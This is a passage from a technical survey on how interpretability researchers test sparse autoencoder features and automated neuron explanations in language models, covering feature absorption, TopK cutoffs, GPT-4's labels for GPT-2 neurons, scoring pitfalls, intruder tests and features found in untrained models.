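A low correlation can result from a flaw in the formula rather than the feature. Hexadecimal, another code for binary data, uses only the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F, which are all base64 characters. Hexadecimal strings therefore pass the base64 formula, even though the dictionary has a separate feature for them. When the team read examples on which the DNA feature and its formula disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. For instance, it fired on "TGG AGT", which the formula rejected because of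 the space.

Reading the disagreements is worthwhile, but it brings human judgement back into a test designed to avoid it, and a researcher who looks for excuses for the feature will find some. It would be safer to correct the formula and run it again on other text. These four features are also unusually easy to define. The team acknowledges that it picked them for that reason, and that even a topic such as fantasy games would be hard to capture with a formula.

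"Deception" is much harder still. The characters of "TGGAGT" nearly settle whether it is a DNA sequence, but the words "I was at home all evening" don't show whether the sentence is a lie, because that depends on where the speaker was and what they believed. A formula would also have to separate lies from text about lying, such as a novel about a con artist. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, make a similar distinction between a model that represents the concept of lying and one that lies.

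### Graded ratings for concepts without a formula

For such concepts, Templeton and colleagues used ratings from Claude 3 Opus instead of the formula. These are the same ratings on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature did well at strong activations and poorly at weak ones. The two middle grades are for partial matches. A text gets 1 if the concept is vaguely related to it or appears far from the token that activated the feature, and 2 if the concept is loosely related to that token or appears near it. The team checked some of the ratings by hand.

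They rated four features in detail, including one for brain sciences and one for transit infrastructure, and all four became less specific as their activations weakened, as the Arabic feature had. They suggest that the model might use weak activations to express uncertainty or a looser association, that the SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong. For example, the transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass parts through. These instructions may be distantly related to tunnels, or the label "transit infrastructure" may not quite match what the feature detects.

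The team hand-picked the four features because their meanings were straightforward. It also rated randomly chosen features and neurons, and the features' activations were significantly more specific than the neurons'.

Unlike the Arabic formula, a rating depends on how the label is worded. A broad label such as "text about places" may be true of nearly every text that activates a feature, and also of millions that don't. The ratings can't reveal this because Claude 3 Opus rates only texts that activate the feature.

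The team found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every sentence. This is better than the living-room feature did in French, but the check covers only a few sentences, all of them directly about the bridge.

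### Counting the misses

To make up for the shortage of suitable text, Tian and colleagues have a language model imitate a feature's examples. For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. They leave the feature's label out of the prompt because, with a label, text that fails to activate the feature could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the label is poor. In early trials, adding automatic labels made the imitations less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

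In this test, 82 of 1,347 features with auto-interpretability scores of 0.9 or more missed at least half of the imitations. Sensitivity and auto-interpretability are only weakly correlated (0.24), so a high score is weak evidence that a feature has few misses.

The result depends on the imitations being good, so the team had people judge 102 texts without knowing where each came from. Of these, 62 were imitations that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real examples, and 16 were imitations written for some other feature. The judges rated all 16 mismatched texts unrelated or only weakly related, so they were paying attention to the pattern. They rated only one of the 62 failed imitations unrelated. They rated 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the real examples. With so few texts, this comparison is imprecise, and the 95% intervals are about 67–87%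 and 64–93%. One judge was also an author of the study, though the blinding limits how much that could matter.

A text that people can't distinguish from the real examples may still lack something that the feature responds to. In that case the feature is reliable but detects something narrower than people think, and relying on its label has the same consequence as if the feature were unreliable.

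Some of the failures may be artefacts. Eight well-scored features didn't fire on any imitation, but for three of them the imitations tended to begin with the word meant to activate the feature. With no text before that word, a feature that depends on context might reasonably not fire.

Filtering is a bigger limitation. A feature entered the test only if it fired on at least 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens, and still fired on at least 90% of those texts after the team cut them to ten tokens on either side of where it fired. Of 10,000 features sampled from the dictionary of about a million, 2,061 passed. The test therefore provides no evidence about rare features or features that need a long passage to fire, and features for abstract concepts such as deception may well need one.

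Tian and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries with about 65,000 features, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on how many features fired per token. With about a million features, it was between 0.85 and 0.87. The filters removed 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest, so the samples aren't equally representative. But the decline persisted with other filter settings and after adjustment for how often features fire. It also appeared in all seven types of SAE in a separate collection of smaller dictionaries.

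### Absorption

One likely cause of these misses is absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature can stop firing on the word "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation vector for "short" is then (1, 1). Two features that each fire at 1 can rebuild this vector with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (1, 1), with its direction scaled to length 1, can rebuild it by firing at √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. The "starts with S" feature stays in the dictionary because it is still used for other words, but it fails to fire on "short".

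Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They combined four directions at random and trained an SAE with four features on the sums. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the first feature stopped firing whenever the second direction was present, and the second feature's direction became the sum of the two directions.

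They then looked for the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, a feature detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. The team had used a linear probe to find a "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as the S feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of that direction as the S feature normally would.

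To check that the model relied on this, the team set the "short" feature to zero. The model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. So on this word, the information about the first letter passed through the "short" feature.

Absorption is harder to deal with than ordinary feature splitting, in which a concept divides along a recognizable line. Another dictionary had separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L", and using both solves the problem. With absorption, the exceptions can be almost any words, and each may have its own feature. The gap at "al-" in the Arabic feature could come from either splitting or absorption. Telling them apart would require the same sort of intervention used for "short".

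Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The trend with width matches the decline that Tian and colleagues measured, although their test doesn't show why a feature failed to fire. The counts are probably too low, because a case counted only if none of the main features fired and a single other feature clearly dominated, and because the method doesn't work in roughly the last third of the model's layers.

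However, absorption is especially likely for first letters, because "starts with S" contains thousands of more specific concepts, one for each word. The rates may therefore not carry over to other concepts, though the mechanism does in principle. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines absorption for any concept that contains a narrower one. For example, a feature for harmful requests might not activate on requests about explosives if those have their own feature, and a monitor that checked only the general feature would miss them.

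### When features compete for a fixed number of places

TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features on each token, have another source of misses. Suppose that *k* is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.10 and 1.09. The third feature fires and the fourth doesn't. If a slight rewording lowers the third score to 1.08, that feature stops firing, even though the evidence for its concept has barely changed.

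Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that letting more features fire at once made rare features less sensitive. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, using three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*, the number of features that can fire on each token. They repeated each combination three times, then measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. For rare features, the average fell from 64.5% at *k* = 32 to 59.1% at 64 and 49.7% at 128. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%.

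The likely explanation is that the highest scores are far apart, while many features further down the list have almost the same score. The last feature included and the first excluded were less than 0.01 apart in 10% of cases at *k* = 32 and in 54% at *k* = 128. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared from the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. At high values of *k*, features can also disappear without being outranked, because the cutoff often falls below zero and the ReLU sets any negative score to zero, even one among the top *k*.

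The reconstructions improved over the same range. In the largest dictionaries, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as *k* rose. Someone choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would have picked one with less reliable rare features.

Huang and colleagues also tried a repair, adding a term to the loss that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competing features when the text is paraphrased. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. This supports their account of the problem in GPT-2. The repair made no real difference in Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer cases lay near the cutoff.

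These findings conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly when more features were active. The two teams measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before passing them to the SAE, although the SAE had learned to reconstruct single tokens. An average of many tokens contains weak traces of many concepts, which may itself push some features below the cutoff. Huang and colleagues' "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, so a feature active on only 0.13%, the share of Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' corpus, would have been too rare to qualify. The Gemma dictionaries in Tian and colleagues' main comparison have a learned threshold for each feature instead of a fixed *k*.

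Choosing a small *k* based on the GPT-2 result would therefore be premature. Testing a particular dictionary takes only one pass over a set of paraphrases, and Huang and colleagues recommend reporting the test's result alongside reconstruction error.

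## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons and how explanations are scored

A formula for Arabic script or a round of blinded human judgements can test a few features, but a large model has far too many for either. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write and score a short explanation, or label, for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Methods for labelling SAE features still follow much the same plan, so its weaknesses matter for them too.

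### From top excerpts to a score

The neurons sit in 48 layers of 6,400 each. Like those in Bricken and colleagues' model, they have a privileged basis. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.
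2. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, written as a list of tokens and activation values. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation.
3. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. This step is called simulation.
4. They scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

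If *a*ᵢ is the real activation on token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the simulated one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on "We visited Paris and Lyon" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Given the label "Paris", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97, even though the label misses one of the two words on which the neuron fired. Large activations dominate the correlation, so a label can miss the weak ones and still score highly.

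The choice of excerpts matters just as much, because most neurons fire rarely and a handful of random excerpts may contain no activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

Even on this measure, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the work. It counted over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the average score was about 0.12. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear meaning, because the explainer or the simulator may have failed. For example, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a simpler prompt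 raised the average for the same random neurons from 0.10 to 0.12, and for the same set of neurons already known to be fairly interpretable from 0.24 to 0.29.

Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on intervention. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 ran, and measured how far its predictions moved. They then compared this with the effect of replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

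$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions with simulated activations}}{\text{change in predictions with the average activation}}$$

If the simulated activations shift the predictions by 0.02 and the average shifts them by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. This score took a lot of compute to calculate, so the team mostly used correlation instead. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy.

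### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring explanations. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied TopK SAEs.) About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% of the model's neurons, had scores of at least 0.8, and the team drew 300 of them at random.

They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every phrase the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each one. To test the second part, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the wrong or ambiguous ones.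 For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a program instead.

On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. These terms treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, the reverse of the terms used for features so far. Precision is the share of phrases fitting the explanation on which the neuron fires, which is the neuron's sensitivity. Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that fit the explanation, which is the neuron's specificity. So the neurons missed about a third of the phrases they supposedly detected, and half of the text that activated them did not fit the explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did carry information about the neurons.

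The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesdays, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for technology words, "specifically focusing on Linux and robots", fired on "Raspberry Pi" but not on "Ubuntu", which is a version of Linux.

One objection to the audit is that it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. The Golden Gate Bridge label can be defended in the same way. A higher threshold might well improve the specificity of 50%, since weak activations often don't fit the explanation. But it couldn't improve the sensitivity of 64%, because a neuron whose activation on "Thursday" doesn't exceed zero can't exceed a higher threshold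 either.

The audit also found a correlation of −0.1 between an explanation's original score and its F1. With 300 neurons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so the correlation may be zero. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones, even if it doesn't rank the good ones correctly. But the result leaves little reason to be confident that an explanation scoring 0.95 is more accurate than one scoring 0.82.

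### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues then checked whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They ran the model on one prompt, saved a neuron's activation, and inserted it while the model processed another prompt. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labeled "years" represents the year, inserting its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

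Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task they tried. That alone would be weak evidence, since a concept may be spread over many neurons, so they also swapped groups of neurons on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations connected them to the relevant concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

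Groups of neurons chosen by explanation generally did no better than random groups. The only exception was numbers, where the advantage was small compared with that of a third method, which picked neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that method accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The test could therefore detect causal neurons, but choosing by explanation mostly missed them. The test covered only a few tasks, though, and a neuron labelled "numbers" might matter in another.

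### What five random texts can miss

An inaccurate explanation can score highly because of how the original method sampled text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top five contain "2000", where the label is right, so the error shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001".

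If a share *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one such excerpt is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For *p* = 0.1%, the chance that the test finds a counterexample is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. The test would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one counterexample.

Excerpts chosen because the neuron fires on them can't show that a label is too broad either. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pet" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The last column of the table gives the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

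| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Specificity alone can't tell "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity alone can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any scoring method. They took a correct concept and either deleted half of its labels at random, which makes it too narrow, or added wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tested passed, including correlation, F1 and the overlap in the table. Correlation failed when it was calculated on top-and-random excerpts. Bills and colleagues therefore chose a reasonable formula but applied it to unsuitable text. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because real mistakes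 are seldom random like the deleted and added labels.

### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features fire on so few tokens that predicting whether a feature fires seems more important than predicting exactly how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and five short texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

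Their main tests used 100 texts on which a feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it didn't. The median accuracy was about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the simpler tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did.

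The two tests catch different mistakes. One feature, labeled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", fired on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because a scorer who sees "is" marked can tell that it is the right kind of word. It scored 0.43 on detection because nearly every text contains a linking verb and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the model to pick out the exact part of the address.

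The sampling problem affects both tests. In a 2024 post on an earlier version of this pipeline, EleutherAI discussed a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it would score very well because random texts rarely contain "stop". The fuzzing scorer in those early experiments was also very poor at recognizing wrongly marked tokens, even though the wrong marks were placed at random. A good fuzzing score could therefore come mostly from accepting correct marks.

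### Rare features and false alarms

In a balanced test, half the texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text, so a good score on a balanced test means something very different from a good score on ordinary text.

Suppose a label is 90% accurate on a balanced test, with errors of both kinds equally common, and the feature fires on one text in 1,000. Someone then uses the label to predict where the feature fires in a million ordinary texts:

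| | Label predicts firing | Label predicts silence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (1,000 texts) | 900 | 100 |
| Feature is silent (999,000 texts) | 99,900 | 899,100 |

The label flags 100,800 texts, and the feature fires on 900 of them, or 0.9%. For the feature to fire on even half of the flagged texts, the label's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%.

Even if a label raises no false alarms on 100 random silent texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if the label caught 90% of the real activations, about 97% of its flags would be wrong. The obvious remedy is to test more silent texts, which takes little compute for labels that can be checked without a language model.

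Plain accuracy on ordinary text is no better a measure, because a label that amounted to "never fires" would be right 99.9% of the time here. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored its rules only on tokens where the neuron fired. This avoids crediting a rule that predicts the neuron never fires, but it doesn't count false alarms on the other tokens.

### Finding the intruder

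All these scores depend on both the feature and its label, so a poor score may be due to a bad label. Intruder detection does not use a label. It comes from research on topic models, which are older statistical methods that sort the words of a text collection into themes.

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to pick the odd one out. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". They compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally predicted unseen text best produced the topics in which people were worst at spotting the added word. A dictionary's reconstruction error may be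 an equally poor guide to whether its features make sense.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. A reader sees five short texts and tries to find the intruder, which activates only other features. The other four activate the feature being tested, at strengths within the same tenth of its activation range. Those four have their activating tokens marked, and the intruder has random tokens marked. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers served as the readers for 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

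Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's results, though people generally did better. If the model had been finding obscure patterns that people can't see, it should have done better than they did.

The test can also show whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, five texts that all activated the same feature, four at similar strengths and one at a different strength, and asked it to pick the odd one out. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, Llama could only guess and would be right about 20% of the time. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, it picked the weak one 51% of the time. This fits the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose weak activations were often on other landmarks.

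A high intruder score means that a feature's texts resemble one another more than they resemble an unrelated text. It doesn't show that the feature represents the same concept in every dataset. BERT's neuron 221, for example, could pass the test on Quora, where an intruder about tax returns would stand out among questions about songs, and pass again on Wikipedia with an entirely different theme. Intruder detection also doesn't measure sensitivity, because it doesn't check for texts that contain the concept but on which the feature fails to activate.

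### Choosing the test texts

Better test texts would fix more of these problems than another scoring formula. The test set should include texts that activate the feature weakly, because labels written from top examples tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The feature also fired on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The label written from top examples scored 0.74 on detection, while a label based on the whole activation range scored 0.93.

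Writing the label from examples across the whole activation range doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label written from top examples scored 0.89, but the one from the whole range was a vague statement about prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. The weaker examples had apparently obscured the pattern. Testing a label on weak activations shows how far down the range it holds, regardless of how it was written.

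The second need is for near misses, texts that almost fit the label or almost activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these would include "stop" after "please" and after "bus". EleutherAI suggests replacing an activating word with a synonym, or using texts that activate features pointing in similar directions. Near misses are much harder than ordinary text, so a label's error rate on them is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong in practice. It makes sense to report this error rate separately from the false-alarm rate on a large random sample.

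The test texts should also be new. Bills and colleagues scored explanations on unseen excerpts, but these came from the same corpus. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on other kinds of text, as the living-room label later did in French.

A label can be tested only if someone can tell whether a text fits it. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. They also cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. That would suit Arabic script or DNA much better than deception, for which the best option is probably a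 written definition with examples of what does and doesn't count.

### The case for automatic scoring

The best argument for automatic scoring is that no other method can cover a whole dictionary of features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read them all. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features with an open model, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Automatic labels also seem to be about as good as human ones on these tests, so hiring people to write the labels wouldn't remove their flaws.

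The scores are also useful for sorting. They clearly separate real labels from random ones, and in the intruder test a language model's ranking of features was close to a human ranking. A researcher with a million features can use scores that take little compute to discard the worst labels, then spend more effort on the features that matter. EleutherAI proposes this kind of pipeline. Even the audit of GPT-4's explanations relied on GPT-3.5 to write the test sentences and judge which activations fitted, so it is as much an argument for better automatic tests as a criticism of the original ones.

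But a score high enough to keep a label on a list of candidates may be far too low to justify using the label in a monitor, as the base-rate example shows. Such a score also doesn't establish that training produced the feature, which requires comparing the score with those from untrained models and from dictionaries with frozen random directions.

Recent work has moved towards stricter scoring. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to divide a neuron's activating texts into separate concepts, write an explanation for each, and score it by how well it predicts activations on held-out data. This could help with neurons like those in GPT-2, where one label may have to cover several unrelated meanings. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticize existing crowdsourced human evaluations as noisy and costly, and point out that they typically assess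 only the inputs that activate a neuron most. They propose two techniques to make broader human tests affordable.

Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features and their labels, still offers the 2023 prompt format, with newer models in place of GPT-4. Its page for one neuron in GPT-2 Small shows two labels made this way, both marked "No Scores". GPT-4 Turbo's label describes words for "personal names or locations", while GPT-5's describes mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. The first label might be a broader version of the part of the second about the basketball player, or one of them might be wrong.

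## Features found in language models that were never trained

To find out whether training produced a well-scored feature, researchers can repeat the whole procedure on an untrained model, whose weights are random numbers.

The check comes from research on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and compared the highlighted pictures. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same pictures throughout. Those pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. An outline of a bird seems to explain why a classifier answered "bird", even if it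 has nothing to do with what the classifier learned.

### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues applied the same check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model whose weights are all random, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
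- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input and output)
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training began
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector

Because the noise hides which word is which, labels for the control should do no better than chance.

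The team trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, or about 262,000 for the largest model. The team drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labelled these features and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The team reported the score as an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

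In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively poorly in small models such as Pythia-70M, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction in most settings. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, and so did changing the dictionary size on Pythia-160M.

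Heap and colleagues published these averages as graphs and also gave individual scores for a few randomly chosen features of the largest model. Over layers 0 to 16, ten features from the trained model average 0.92, ten from the random model with trained embeddings average 0.83, and ten from the control average 0.51. Ten features from each are too few to tell whether the trained model really scores higher than the random one, but both clearly score higher than the control.

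The scores also depended little on the dictionary's quality. On Pythia-1B, the team tried a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation vector, with four active features per token. It rebuilt the activations much less accurately than the standard dictionary, but its labels scored about the same.

The problem also appears outside Pythia. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the feature labels could still get high detection scores. This evidence is weaker because, by their description of the standard test, 12 of the 14 texts used to score a label activate the feature, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 86% of the time.

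### How a random network keeps words apart

One explanation starts from the text. Any given word is absent from almost every position in a corpus, so a list of what is present at each position would be nearly all zeros. Call this list *z*, and let the columns of a matrix *D* hold the direction for each item on it. The input vector is then *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* produces

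$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list *z* is the same, and an SAE may be able to recover it.

Suppose "papers" has the direction (1, 0), "tasks" has the direction (0, 1), and *W* has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3). An occurrence of "papers" at strength 3 enters the layer as (3, 0) and leaves it as (6, 3). "Tasks" at the same strength enters as (0, 3) and leaves as (−3, 9). After the layer, every occurrence of "papers" lies along (2, 1), and every occurrence of "tasks" lies along (−1, 3). A feature that detects either word is as easy to find as before, even though the layer has learned nothing about what the words mean.

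Real networks also apply functions such as ReLU, which this algebra leaves out, so Heap and colleagues built a toy model. They drew 10,000 samples of three sparse quantities, compressed each sample into two numbers and passed it through a small random network with a ReLU. On a graph, the inputs lay mostly along a few arms, one for each direction. The outputs did too, with fewer points between the arms. A random network might therefore sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

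A larger version used 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, SAEs recovered the original features almost perfectly from these inputs. The team then compared this data with random noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser activations than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network. So SAEs can represent even noise fairly sparsely once it has passed through a random network, and some of the sparsity may come from the architecture instead of the text.

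Heap and colleagues leave open which source matters more in full-sized models. Text seems more likely to explain the readable labels. Sparsity that a network creates out of noise could help an SAE rebuild the activations, but it would give a labeller no words to describe. The control's near-chance scores fit this explanation, but they aren't a clean test of it because the control runs noise through trained weights.

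### Counting the words that activate a feature

If random networks mostly pass on the identity of words, their features should respond to single words more often than those of trained networks. Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. Take a feature's top examples, and let *p*ᵥ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *v*. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

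A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

This measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained versions, average entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. The control had high entropy at every layer because its features fired on unrelated words.

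These examples come from the largest model. The published entropies appear to use a smaller scale than the formula above, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Version | Layer | What the published examples share | Entropy | Fuzzing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | The word "black" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 16 | House numbers in addresses | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of surnames | 0.64 | 0.90 |
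| Random, trained embeddings | 16 | The word "record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 4 | The letters "scar", as in "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Control | 16 | Nothing obvious | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The "Black" and "record" features get nearly the same score, though only one comes from a trained model. The house-number feature has no counterpart among the random models' features, because it fires on different numbers and its label still predicts where it fires. Across the full sample, the random models' features tended to score worse as their entropy rose. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high score.

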